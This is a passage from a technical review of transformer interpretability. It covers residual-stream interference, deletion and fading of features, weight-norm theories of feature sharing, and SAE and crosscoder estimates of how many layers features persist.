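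Learned directions can also interfere more than random ones, because related features may point in similar directions and features may crowd into a small part of the stream. If the 100 features in the example occupied only 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the noise would be 0.5, as large as the threshold. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the token embeddings, which are the stream's initial vectors, are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of its dimensions. They took this as a sign that most dimensions are free for other layers to use. The formula n/d is therefore only a reference point, and the actual noise depends on which features are active together and how training has placed them.

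### Interference in a trained model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. They rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct links (virtual weights) between tokens, positions, features and outputs. These links all have to run through the same 256 dimensions. They call a link an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

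For example, the token "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE should lead to "E", but its strongest output link favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this link changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Similarly, a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its strongest links to Arabic characters.

Turner and colleagues then estimated how much each link changes the model's output, using about 537 million tokens of text. The link from "IN" to "utions" had roughly a thousandth of the effect of the strongest links from the same token, because other parts of the model almost always outweighed it. When they removed the 70% of links with the least effect, the loss rose by about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. In every family of links, the strongest helpful link had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

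Interference therefore exists in a trained transformer, but mostly where it does little damage. The formula n/d gives every disturbed reading equal weight, so it probably overstates the harm done by a typical idle feature. This evidence is limited because the model has no normalisation and only one layer. The experiment therefore cannot measure the harm a feature does in the layers that carry it unused before a later layer reads it.

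In deep models, the residual stream may have to hold a lot of information at once. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers, but it did affect the prediction. If these layers barely build on one another, the information they need must already be in the stream when the second half begins. The researchers suggest that the stream's width may therefore be an important bottleneck, but they did not vary the width to test this.

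### Do transformers delete features they no longer need?

A layer could free up room in the stream by reading a feature and writing its negative, which cancels it. Elhage and colleagues expected this room to be in high demand. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream and another 100 have yet to read from it. The researchers reported "hints" that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) delete what earlier layers wrote. For example, some neurons had output weights that pointed strongly against their input weights. They added that these neurons and heads might delete a feature only under certain conditions, in which case the deletion could be part of a computation rather than a way to save space.

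A network needs weights to delete an unused feature. In a linear block that multiplies its input by two matrices, the squared weights needed to cancel one direction add up to at least 2, half for reading the direction and half for writing its negative. This roughly limits the harm an unused feature can do, because a well-trained network would remove the feature if its noise did more harm than the weights needed to remove it.

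Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, tested the claim in a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional stream. They tracked how much of each component's output remained in the stream at later points. One first-layer attention head's output stayed almost intact through the second layer, then largely disappeared at the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in that step wrote in the opposite direction, removing a median of about 91% of that output. To test whether these heads were responding to the output or only happened to oppose it, they removed it from the heads' input. The share left after the third layer's attention step rose from 12% to 91%, so most of the deletion depended on the heads reading the output.

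This is good evidence that a transformer can delete what an earlier layer wrote, but weaker evidence that it does so to free space for other features. When Janiak and colleagues fed the first-layer head unrelated text, the head's direct contribution to the four predictions they tested hardly changed. So much of what the later heads removed may have been a near-constant output, which adds little noise because later layers can correct for it. The experiment also covered only one head in one small model, and it didn't measure whether later layers read other features more accurately after the deletion.

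In small transformers that sort sequences, information seems to stay in the residual stream after it has been used. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that most of the trained models still sorted correctly when the first attention step's output was removed from the stream right after the first MLP had read it. The MLP's output therefore already contained everything these models needed from the attention output, which they had kept in the stream even though nothing later depended on it. A few other models failed after the removal, and in these the second attention step still used parts of the stream besides the MLP's output. A sorting task may not crowd the stream enough to make deletion worthwhile, so this result is weak evidence about language models.

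In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) used the weights of 12 language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, to compare what each MLP neuron reads with what it writes. Neurons that strengthen what they read dominate the early and middle layers, while neurons that weaken it appear mostly in the last few. The weakening neurons seem unlikely to be there to make room in the residual stream, since few layers are left to use it. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that they remove properties of the text that don't help to predict the next token.

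One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B might be correcting interference. It weakens the direction for the word "again", and also weakens the opposite direction when it appears in texts unrelated to "again". Gerstner and Schütze guess that unrelated features sometimes push the stream that way because there are more concepts than dimensions. If so, the model uses some of its weights to reduce interference without deleting the features that cause it.

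Older models may differ. Work that Gerstner and Schütze cite found that GPT-2's weakening neurons are mostly in the earlier layers, where deleting a feature could free up room for many later components.

Csordás and colleagues found nearly the reverse of Gerstner and Schütze's pattern when they compared the directions of each layer's output and the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, after a short initial phase, most layers in the first half wrote partly against the stream, as if erasing it, while layers in the second half wrote along with it. Both results can be right because they measure different things. Gerstner and Schütze looked at the weights of single neurons, regardless of how often each is active, whereas Csordás and colleagues looked at the combined output of attention and MLP on ten maths problems. A few strong directions can dominate the stream, so a layer that only shrinks those directions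 would seem to erase everything. Csordás and colleagues also warn that overlapping features make their comparison hard to interpret. Neither result shows how many features transformers delete, or whether those features are the unused ones.

### Fading as the stream grows

A feature can also add less noise in later layers even if no layer deletes it. The residual stream in GPT2-XL (2019) grows by 4.5% a layer. If that rate held for all 48 layers, a feature written once at the start would shrink about eightfold relative to the stream (1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3). Noise variance is proportional to the square of a feature's strength, so by the end the feature would add only about 1/68 of its original noise variance.

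Fading also limits the total. The noise variance that a feature adds falls by about 8% with each layer, and the contributions form a geometric series:

1 + 1/1.045² + 1/1.045⁴ + … ≈ 12

The feature adds no more total noise variance, however long it stays in the stream, than it would in 12 layers at full strength. It takes up more room the more layers it spans, but the increase is very small after the first few dozen.

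Fading also weakens the signal for later layers that need to read it. Between layers 5 and 45, the French feature would shrink from a strength of 1 to about 0.17. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so if the typical noise from other features stays at 0.16, the French feature is barely distinguishable from noise at layer 45. Some layer in between has to write the feature again, or at least strengthen it. Fading therefore reduces the interference a feature causes after its last reader, but it also means that keeping the feature readable for a distant layer takes extra writing.

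Cancelling an old feature may be harder than overshadowing it, because normalisation removes the stream's overall size from each layer's input, which makes it hard for a layer to write a negative of the right size. The deletion that Janiak and colleagues found was imprecise. In a quarter of cases the six heads removed less than 70% of the earlier output, and in another quarter they overshot by at least 13%.

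The residual stream also grows in newer models, at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports measurements for three models, which the table lists with the older figure for GPT2-XL. Each rate covers only the layers analysed and may not hold elsewhere in the same model.

| Model | Growth per layer | Growth over the layers analysed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 4.5% | 4.9-fold |
| GPT-2 small | 11.1% | 4.3-fold |
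| Gemma-2-2B | 7.7% | 1.5-fold |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.6% | 4.4-fold |

At the rate for Qwen3-8B-Base, a feature that no layer strengthens would lose half its share of the stream in about two and a half layers. In Gemma-2-2B, it would still have two-thirds of its share at the end of the range. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports a much larger increase for Llama-3.2-1B, about a hundredfold by layer 31, but that model has only 16 layers, so the figure is unreliable.

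Features can also fade at different rates within a model. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that each layer's output is fairly large relative to the stream in the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. Features should therefore fade more slowly through much of the second half. The relative size of the outputs was steadier in the Qwen 3 models.

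#### Does a growing stream always mean fading features?

The length of the stream is an imperfect guide to fading. If a layer made every feature 4.5% stronger, the stream would grow by 4.5% and every feature would keep its share. A feature fades when the stream grows faster than the feature does, either because layers write new features or because they strengthen only some of the old ones.

The growth may also come from a few coordinates of the stream with very large values. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that these "massive activations" can dominate the stream's length while staying roughly constant from one input to the next. When a layer normalises the stream, these large values shrink the French feature and the noise from other features by the same factor, so a later layer could recover the feature by reading it with larger weights.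 To find out how far features fade, researchers would have to compare a feature's strength with the variation in the stream, not with the stream's length.

The growth also need not serve any purpose. Csordás and colleagues point out that before training, every layer writes an output of about the same expected size, so the stream grows because outputs accumulate. If the outputs point in independent directions, the stream's length rises with the square root of the number of layers. It would then triple from layer 5 to layer 45, about half the increase implied by GPT2-XL's growth rate. Training could keep later layers influential by giving them larger weights, but weight decay discourages this.

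*LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes that growth is useful for a reason unrelated to memory, because the length of the stream encodes a layer's depth in the network. It contrasts this with methods that damp growth as a defect. Growth also depends heavily on the architecture, since one design in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reduced the length of the stream about 120-fold. If fading is a by-product of the architecture, it will equally affect features that one distant layer needs and features that no layer needs.

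#### The cost of writing a feature again

When a feature's reader is many layers away, fading reduces the room the feature takes up but adds to the weights it needs. The previous section's rough estimate for GPT2-XL puts this addition far below the weights needed to copy the feature through a plain network, but it increases with span, as the hypothesis's first claim requires.

Many neurons could do this. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gerstner and Schütze found that about a quarter of all MLP neurons write in a direction similar to one that they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches about half. More than 80% of these neurons strengthen what they read, usually only when a second direction is also present. But few write back exactly the direction they read. A neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin", one of their examples, adds related information and may do little to preserve the original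 feature. Gerstner and Schütze analysed only the weights and did not switch any neurons off, so they could not tell whether older features would become unreadable without these neurons.

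## Does the cost of carrying features favour broadly useful ones?

Even if carrying a feature places a burden on the network, we still need to explain why the features that survive should be useful to many layers. The natural explanation is that layers can share a feature. The burden depends on how far the feature travels, so once a network carries the French feature from layer 5 to layer 45, any layer on the way can read it without adding to that burden. Each new reader needs its own weights to read the feature, but it would need those wherever the feature came from.

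Suppose that in a plain network, writing a feature counts as one unit and each layer that copies it counts as another. Carrying a feature from layer 5 to layer 45 then adds up to 40 units, one for layer 5 and 39 for the layers in between.

| Written at | Read at | Units | Units per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | Layers 20 and 45 | 40 | 20 |
| Layer 5 | Every layer from 6 to 45 | 40 | 1 |
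| Layer 44 | Layer 45 | 1 | 1 |

The feature with two distant readers costs twenty times as much per reading as the feature with forty. But the local feature, with a single reader in the next layer, costs the same per reading as the one that every layer uses. The cost per reading rises when a feature is carried through many layers that don't read it, not simply because it has few readers. A network could therefore keep its carrying costs very low by using only local features, none of them broadly useful.

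Averages also overstate how much early readers help to justify carrying a feature further. Suppose layers 6 to 20 all read the French feature, and then no layer reads it until layer 45. Carrying the feature takes an average of 2.5 units for each of its 16 readings, but each reading in effect adds the distance from the previous one, so the benefit of the reading at layer 45 has to justify 25 units by itself. This favours features whose readers follow closely on one another, and even a feature with many readers can lose its last one if the gap before it is too long.

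In a transformer, a carried feature mostly takes up room, and it takes up less as it fades relative to the growing residual stream. At GPT2-XL's growth rate, a feature carried for 40 layers adds as much noise variance as it would in about 11.5 layers at full strength. Per reading, that is 5.8 units for the feature with two readers and 0.29 for the feature with forty, compared with 1 for the local feature. Fading therefore gives a widely read feature an advantage over a local one, though its later readers receive a faint signal unless some layer strengthens it.

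### Rebuilding a feature instead of carrying it

A network can also drop the French feature after layer 20 and compute it again at layer 44. If the words of the passage are still in the activations because other computations need them, recomputing the feature uses fewer resources whenever the second detector takes less than the 25 units required to carry it.

If nothing else uses the words, the network has to carry the feature's inputs just for that feature. Suppose the detector relies on twelve cues, such as accents and common short words. Carrying all twelve from layer 20 to layer 44 would take 288 units, against 25 for the finished feature, so it is much more efficient to compute the feature early and carry the result.

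The same reasoning can favour a general feature over several specific ones. Suppose five late layers each need something different that follows from the text being French, such as how to punctuate a quotation or where to put an adjective. Carrying five specific features past 25 layers takes 125 units. Carrying only the French feature takes 25, and the network has to build the five specific ones in either case. This is probably the best argument that carrying costs favour general features. However, it favours compact features from which later layers can build what they need, and such a feature might be used only by layers near the end of the network.

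### The smallest sufficient set

The theorems about deep linear networks imply a lower cost for one kind of sharing, in which several outputs depend on the same direction. Suppose four outputs all depend on one direction, each with a weight of 1. The whole map then has a single direction of strength 2 (the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), and its cost over 40 layers is 40·2^(2/40), or about 41. If each output depended on its own direction, the cost would be 160.

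But these four users are all outputs, and the theorems show no similar advantage for features used by intermediate layers. In the low-cost plain network that Jacot constructed to bound the cost from above, most layers only copy. The few dimensions that remain after the bottleneck pass through nearly the whole network before any layer computes with them. Under the hypothesis, this is the kind of feature that should be disfavoured. The penalty reduces the number of dimensions carried, but not the number of layers they pass through before they are used.

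The dimensions a network keeps depend on what determines its output. For example, ten early layers might use a verb's tense to work out the order of events, when the answer depends only on that order. A network that minimises its dimensions would then drop the tense and keep the order, even if only one late layer uses the order. The theory also doesn't determine which features an investigator would find, because a network can use two dimensions to carry either two numbers, u and v, or their sum and difference.

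#### A proof of sharing within one layer

Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, proved that weight decay can directly favour shared features. They studied networks with one layer of neurons and several outputs. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the function unchanged, so weight decay can rescale the two weight vectors to reduce their sum of squares. This sum is smallest when the vectors have equal length, and the neuron's penalty is then proportional to the product of their lengths.

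If a neuron's input weights have a fixed length of 1, its penalty is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared output weights. Eight identical neurons that each feed a different output with a weight of 1 have a total penalty of 8. One neuron that feeds all eight outputs with the same weight has a penalty of √8, about 2.8, and a ninth output would add only 0.17.

Shenouda and colleagues showed that if two neurons serve separate outputs and their input weights are close enough, replacing them with one shared neuron always lowers the training objective. The neurons don't have to be identical, which they rarely are in practice. How close the weights have to be depends on the data and the strength of the penalty.

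Here broadly useful features are favoured, but the proof doesn't depend on a cost of carrying them. Everything that uses the shared neuron's output is in the next layer, so the output never has to pass through a layer that doesn't use it. A network could share features heavily within every layer and still have no feature that is used by layers far apart.

### Small circuits share their parts

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) makes the most ambitious theoretical case for reuse. It relates residual networks to circuits made of AND, OR and NOT nodes, where a circuit's size is its number of nodes. If eight parts of a circuit use the output of the same 10-node part, the circuit can include that part once, using 10 nodes, instead of eight times, using 80. Replacing the eight copies with one shared part doesn't change the circuit's output, so the smallest circuit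 never computes the same thing from the same inputs twice.

To connect networks with circuits, Jacot asked how many of a network's weights one could remove without changing its output much. The answer depends on

R_lin(θ) = |θ₁|·I₁ + |θ₂|·I₂ + …

where θ_i is a weight and I_i its influence, meaning how much the output changes, in root mean square over the inputs, for a small change in that weight. Now multiply every weight by a random factor that has mean 1 but is often zero. If weight i keeps an expected λ_i units of the pruning budget, it adds a squared error of about (|θ_i|·I_i)²/λ_i. The best way to divide the budget is in proportion to |θ_i|·I_i. To keep the total error at ε, the network then needs at most about

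R_lin²/ε²

non-zero weights, however many it had at first. With R_lin = 3 and ε = 0.1, about 900 are enough.

This calculation ignores how errors combine when many weights change together. Jacot therefore used a stricter measure, R, for the theorem. R replaces average influence with worst-case sensitivity and accounts for the largest value each activation reaches. It is always at least half of R_lin.

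Write C for the size of the smallest circuit that computes a function to within ε, and suppose that C grows as a power of 1/ε. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a condition on the smoothness of the function, the theorem then implies that the smallest R with which a residual network reaches the same accuracy lies between two limits:

ε·√C ≲ R ≲ ε·C

The upper limit comes from building a residual network that imitates the circuit, and the lower one from pruning a network down to a circuit. The two limits use slightly different measures of error and circuit size, and the upper one counts deep circuits as larger. Because the limits differ by a square root, translating a circuit into a network and back can square its size. Minimising R might therefore yield a circuit of a million nodes when a thousand would be enough. Jacot suspects this happens only for functions whose best circuits have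 very irregular intermediate steps.

#### The bound leaves room for copies

The theorem's squared bound is loose compared with what sharing saves. Suppose the 10-node part with eight users belongs to a circuit with 20 other nodes. The circuit has 30 nodes if the users share one copy of the part and 100 if each has its own, while the bound is 900. A network with minimal R could therefore keep all eight copies without violating the bound.

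The bound does rule out wholesale copying when reuse is nested. Suppose twenty 10-node parts form a chain in which each part uses the previous part's output twice. With sharing, the circuit has 200 nodes, and its squared size is 40,000. Copying at every stage doubles the number of copies each time, which brings the total to about 10 million nodes. But each part's output is used only by the next part, so even here the best circuit needs no long-lasting feature.

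The size of a circuit doesn't depend on how far apart a part and its users are, so eight users spread over forty layers save the same 70 nodes as eight users side by side. Distance doesn't matter in Jacot's residual networks either. When he translates a circuit into a network, variables that no later step uses stay in the stream until the last layer drops them, and he assumes that the stream is wide enough to hold them. The theory therefore contains neither of the carrying costs that the hypothesis relies on. Without those costs, distant layers can easily share a feature, but they have no advantage over neighbouring layers.

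The measure somewhat favours features that are active on many inputs. Suppose two features have the same effect when active, but one is active on 4% of inputs and the other on 1%. The rarer feature can reduce the squared error by only a quarter as much. Its weights have half the root-mean-square influence, so it adds half as much to R_lin and reduces the error half as much per unit of R_lin. Under ordinary weight decay, which ignores how often a feature is active, it would reduce the error only a quarter as much per unit of penalty.

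That difference also shows that R_lin is distinct from the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises. In a 50-layer plain linear network that shrinks a signal of typical size 1 to 0.01, the squared weights sum to at least 41.6, but R_lin is only 0.5 because each weight has very little influence on the output.

### Short programs share their routines

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a tighter result about the ordinary weight norm, but for a less ordinary network. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. As K grows, the smallest sum of squared weights that computes the function approaches

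δ²·K/log₂K

where δ is the spacing between the values a weight can take. The theorem assumes that spacing and the largest allowed weight stay fixed, that the network applies one transformer block over and over, and that its context grows by one position with every pass. The growing context serves as an unlimited memory, which makes it possible for the network to run any program.

With a fixed spacing, every non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the sum, so the network with the smallest sum has few non-zero weights. Most of the information lies in their positions, and each position carries roughly log₂K bits. A program can simulate the network from a list of its non-zero weights and their positions. Conversely, Musat wrote an arbitrary program into the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and added a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program. For a program of about a million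 bits, the formula gives about 52,000 weights of size δ. The bounds from these two constructions agree to leading order, unlike Jacot's limits.

A program can stay short by reusing routines. It can call one addition routine on eight different pairs of numbers, whereas a circuit needs eight adders because the inputs differ. An ordinary feedforward network is more like the circuit. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that such a network cannot use the same weights for two additions at the same time. Musat's network can use the same weights on successive passes.

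For the same reason, the theorem has little bearing on whether a network carries features across layers. Program length doesn't include running time, so a program that works out the language of a text forty times can be as short as one that works it out once and stores the answer. Storing the answer doesn't add more to the norm than recomputing it, because the block has skip connections, and even a weight that copied the feature would count only once however often the block ran. Minimising the norm therefore doesn't generally favour one French feature that lasts for forty passes over forty short-lived ones.

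### Does training find shared solutions?

Both theorems are about minima, and Musat's covers only the global optimum. He also gives a reason not to expect small norms by chance. If one draws the weights of ever larger networks independently at random, in the limit either almost none have a small norm or almost none ever produce an output.

Jacot is more hopeful about gradient descent, at least for hard functions. If halving the error takes more than four times as many nodes, then the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities. He estimates from published results that language models are far inside this range, with an exponent of about 18, so halving the error would take about 260,000 times as many nodes. This bound on sums makes optimisation easier, and he reports early signs that networks learn one sub-circuit at a time, but he leaves the proof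 to future work.

However, experiments on small networks found that they learned the same operation twice instead of reusing it. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on two separate additions, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. They then searched for the weights that each addition needed and removed those needed for the first. A feedforward network still got 94% of the second sums right but only 20% of the first. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so it could have used one adder twice, but it got 100% of the second sums right and only 2% of the first. Showing it one pair at a time made little difference. The researchers concluded that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike.

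Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that such duplication is typical of ordinary training. They took networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing among variants, and trained other networks by gradient descent to produce the same images. The bred networks often handled a regularity such as symmetry once, while the trained ones split it into redundant pieces. To compare the two kinds, they converted the bred networks into standard layered ones, replacing each connection that skipped several layers with a chain of exact copies. So some of the better-organised networks contained long chains that only carried a feature forward unchanged, which a cost of carrying features should discourage.

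*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives a simpler case. A network built by hand can compute the absolute value of x so that one weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. Most networks trained from scratch don't learn this arrangement, so changing one weight doesn't change both sides together. All these networks are tiny, and the claim that large models duplicate concepts in the same way is still a conjecture.

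There are signs of sharing in at least one language model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identified the components that Llama-3.2-3B needs for each of six tasks and found 17 common to all six, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. This is weak evidence that the tasks share features, because two tasks can use different features of the same block. A block used in all six tasks may also write features that only the next layer reads.

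## How many layers do features last in trained transformers?

The hypothesis is about features that stay available across many layers, so it matters how common they are. Published estimates differ widely. More than half of the features in GPT-2 small disappear at each layer by one measure, while another shows that an earlier layer's activations predict a large share of the variation in a later layer's. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what researchers count as the same feature at two layers.

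### Matching separate dictionaries

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and recorded the activity of the 24,576 items in each layer's SAE dictionary. To match items across the separate SAEs, they calculated the correlation between every two items in adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs. They said an item "passed through" if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some item in the next layer, and "disappeared" if it did not. An item "appeared" if it had no such match in the layer before. More than half of the items appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

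Some features lasted much longer. One that was active on words such as "panic" had a counterpart in every layer from 0 to 6. Such long-lasting features are compatible with rapid turnover. If each feature in layer 0 had a 50% chance of surviving each layer, one in 64 would survive six layers, or nearly 400 features.

A threshold of 0.95 is strict. Suppose the French feature is active at a constant strength on 2% of tokens, and the next layer refines it by switching it off on some of them. If it stays active on a share s of its original tokens, the correlation between the old version and the new one is

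√(0.98s / (1 − 0.02s))

| Correlation threshold | Smallest share of the original tokens that still counts as a match |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 25% |

With a matching threshold of 0.95, a layer that corrects the French feature on a tenth of its tokens is counted as removing one feature and adding another. A looser threshold would treat the corrected feature as the same one, but a threshold of 0.5 could also match the French feature with one for French recipes, if recipes made up a quarter of the French text. Balcells and colleagues chose 0.95 by reading descriptions of randomly chosen pairs and judging whether the two features meant the same thing. One pair that scored 0.83 consisted of a feature for British Columbia and one for places followed by abbreviated state names. Stecher and colleagues, who follow features across saved copies of a model during training, accept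 matches of 0.5 or higher. Loosening the threshold can only lower the measured turnover, so "more than half" describes turnover when features must be nearly identical to match.

Some of the turnover may come from the SAEs themselves. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Two SAE dictionaries could therefore fail to match even if the layer between them changed nothing. Matching two SAEs trained on the same layer would give a useful baseline. If only 60% of their features matched, a 50% match between adjacent layers would indicate little real change.

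Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features were in the part of the stream that the next layer's SAE fails to reconstruct. They found no sign of the features there and suggested that they had split or merged. But a feature that splits in the dictionary may still be in the stream. If the next dictionary replaces a French feature with separate ones for French news and French fiction, the two together may still point along the original French direction, and a later layer could use it as before.

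#### Matching by direction

Other researchers compare the directions of dictionary items using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). This needs no text, but it assumes that a feature keeps its direction. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) applied it to Gemma 2 2B in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. For each feature in a layer's output, they found the most similar item in the stream before the layer, in the MLP output and in the attention output, then checked which of these were active at the same time as the feature. After layer 18 of 26, fewer features seemed to come from the MLP alone and more from the preceding stream, so new features became rarer late in the network, whereas in GPT-2 small they became more common.

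Both the models and the criteria differ. Laptev and colleagues' method may find more persistence in any model, because there is always a most similar feature, however dissimilar it is, and being active at the same time is a much weaker requirement than a correlation of 0.95.

Matching features by direction can also miss connections between them. Droste and colleagues studied how the MLP in layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small research model, changes the stream. In 38,125 cases, deleting one item from the MLP's output changed a feature in the resulting stream by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these cases, the changed feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 both with the deleted item and with the earlier stream feature that accompanied it. In a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 53.6%. Matching by direction would count many of these features as new, even though earlier features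 may have helped to produce them.

The lowest estimate comes from Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells rather than language. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) finds that only 2–3% of its features match one in the adjacent layer, and that 98.2% of first-layer features last three layers or fewer. This study also compares directions, so layers that rotate their representations could produce the same result without losing any information.

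### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided matching by training a single SAE on residual stream activations from every layer, with each layer's activations as a separate training example. An item active at layers 5, 6 and 7 on the same token has lasted three layers. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as well as GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their standard dictionary had 64 times as many items as the stream has dimensions, with 32 items active at a time.

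Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers. On a single prompt, however, most were active at only one, and the layer varied from token to token. The expectation had been that a feature would switch on at some layer and stay on.

To quantify this, Lawson and colleagues calculated the variance of the layer number at which an item is active, giving more weight to layers where it is more active. For each item, this variance has two parts:

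variance over all tokens = average variance within a token + variance between tokens

Over all tokens, a single item's variance averaged 54–88% of the variance for all items combined. Only about 1–10% of an item's variance was within a single token.

These shares can be roughly converted into numbers of layers. In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is (24² − 1)/12, or about 48. An item with 88% of that has a variance of 42, of which 0.42 to 4.2 is within a token. A run of m equally active layers has a variance of (m² − 1)/12, so the within-token variance corresponds to a run of about 2.5 to 7 layers. These figures are averages, so many items could be active at only one layer while a few last much longer.

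The SAE might make features seem shorter-lived than they are. As later layers write new features and the stream grows, the French feature could drop from 30th to 40th place among the strongest items. The SAE would then set it to zero, even though no layer had removed it. The SAE might also learn several versions of the French feature for use at different layers. Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates and found few pairs of items with very similar directions, compared with an artificial dictionary made of noisy copies. Near-identical duplicates are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the SAE could still have learned versions that point in quite different directions.

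#### Changes of basis and model size

A feature may persist but change direction from layer to layer. To allow for this, Lawson and colleagues used a "tuned lens", a learned linear map (plus a constant) that translates each layer's activations into the coordinates of the last layer. They expected this correction to make items active at more layers. Instead, the variance for a single item over many tokens fell to 37–41% of the total. The share within a token rose, and plots for a single prompt looked slightly more spread out, but some of that rise may only reflect a smaller denominator, because the share is a fraction of the variance that fell. The correction therefore didn't clearly make features last longer.

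The variance over many tokens broadly increased with model size, but the number of layers at which an item was active on at least 0.1% of tokens did not. Activations at adjacent layers were also more similar in larger models. This similarity could make features seem to last longer in larger models even if no more layers used them.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several layers at once. For activations x₁, x₂, … at the different layers, it computes

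z = σ(E₁ᵀx₁ + E₂ᵀx₂ + … + b), then x̂_l = D_l·z + b_l

Here z lists the activity of each item, E_l and D_l are the weights that read and reconstruct layer l, and σ again leaves most entries at zero. An item can have a different direction at each layer, so the French feature can rotate between layers and still be the same item.

The drawback is that each item has only one activity per token, shared by all the layers. Its direction can have a different length at each layer, but those lengths are the same for every token. The French item therefore can't last three layers on one token and ten on another. Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design and dropped it partly because it couldn't show items switching on and off across layers.

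A crosscoder can place a feature too early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that an "acausal" crosscoder can read from any layer, including later ones. It could therefore mark the French feature as active at layers where the model has not yet identified the language. A "causal" crosscoder avoids this by determining each layer's features from only that layer and earlier ones.

In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured how many layers a crosscoder's features depend on. They fed the crosscoder eight middle layers of a model, blanked one layer at a time and recorded how much each feature's activity changed. They then added up each feature's changes and divided by the largest, which gives 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. For Pythia-410M, the average was about 2. The same calculation with the lengths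 of the features' directions gave more than 7, because those lengths tend to be similar at every layer. The lengths alone could therefore suggest that most features span many layers.

The low score means that the crosscoder gets most of its information about an item from one or two layers, but the feature may still be present in the others. If the French feature is readable at all eight layers, the crosscoder can detect it from just one, and its training doesn't reward using the rest.

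Demou and colleagues then trained factorised crosscoders, which build each item's weights at each layer from a small set of shared patterns. They also blanked each layer at random with a probability of 5%, so about a third of the training examples lacked at least one of the eight layers (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Together, these changes roughly doubled the average score, but the shared patterns alone did not raise it. In Gemma 2 2B, an item for US states and cities scored 6.9, compared with 1.0 for one that detected digits.

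An item can survive the loss of a layer only if other layers contain related information. The higher scores are therefore good evidence that some features are readable at many layers. But the blanking rewards items that draw on many layers, so the average score depends on the training method as well as the transformer.

Cross-layer transcoders come closer to measuring whether a feature is used, because they reconstruct what each MLP adds to the stream instead of the stream itself. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes how a feature detected at an early layer can contribute directly to reconstructing a later MLP's output, which helps separate new features from those carried forward. But the French feature might help predict an MLP's output even if the MLP computed that output from something else.

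### How much is new at each layer?

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to remove what earlier layers had already supplied before training an SAE. They fitted a linear map A and a constant c that predict a later layer's activations h₂ from an earlier layer's activations h₁, and trained the SAE only on the remainder:

r = h₂ − (A·h₁ + c)

The layers compared were six apart in Pythia-1.4B and four, six or eight apart in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, a map from the earlier layer's activations to the later layer's explained a large share of the later layer's variance. In Gemma, that share fell as the layers got further apart. By this estimate, much of a later layer's activations is carried forward from the earlier layer.

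This is compatible with the high turnover in GPT-2 small. A few strong directions can account for most of the variance, so a linear map could predict nearly all of it while missing many weaker features. The map's accuracy can also overstate how much is carried forward, because if a layer adds two old features to make a new one, the map can predict the new one perfectly.

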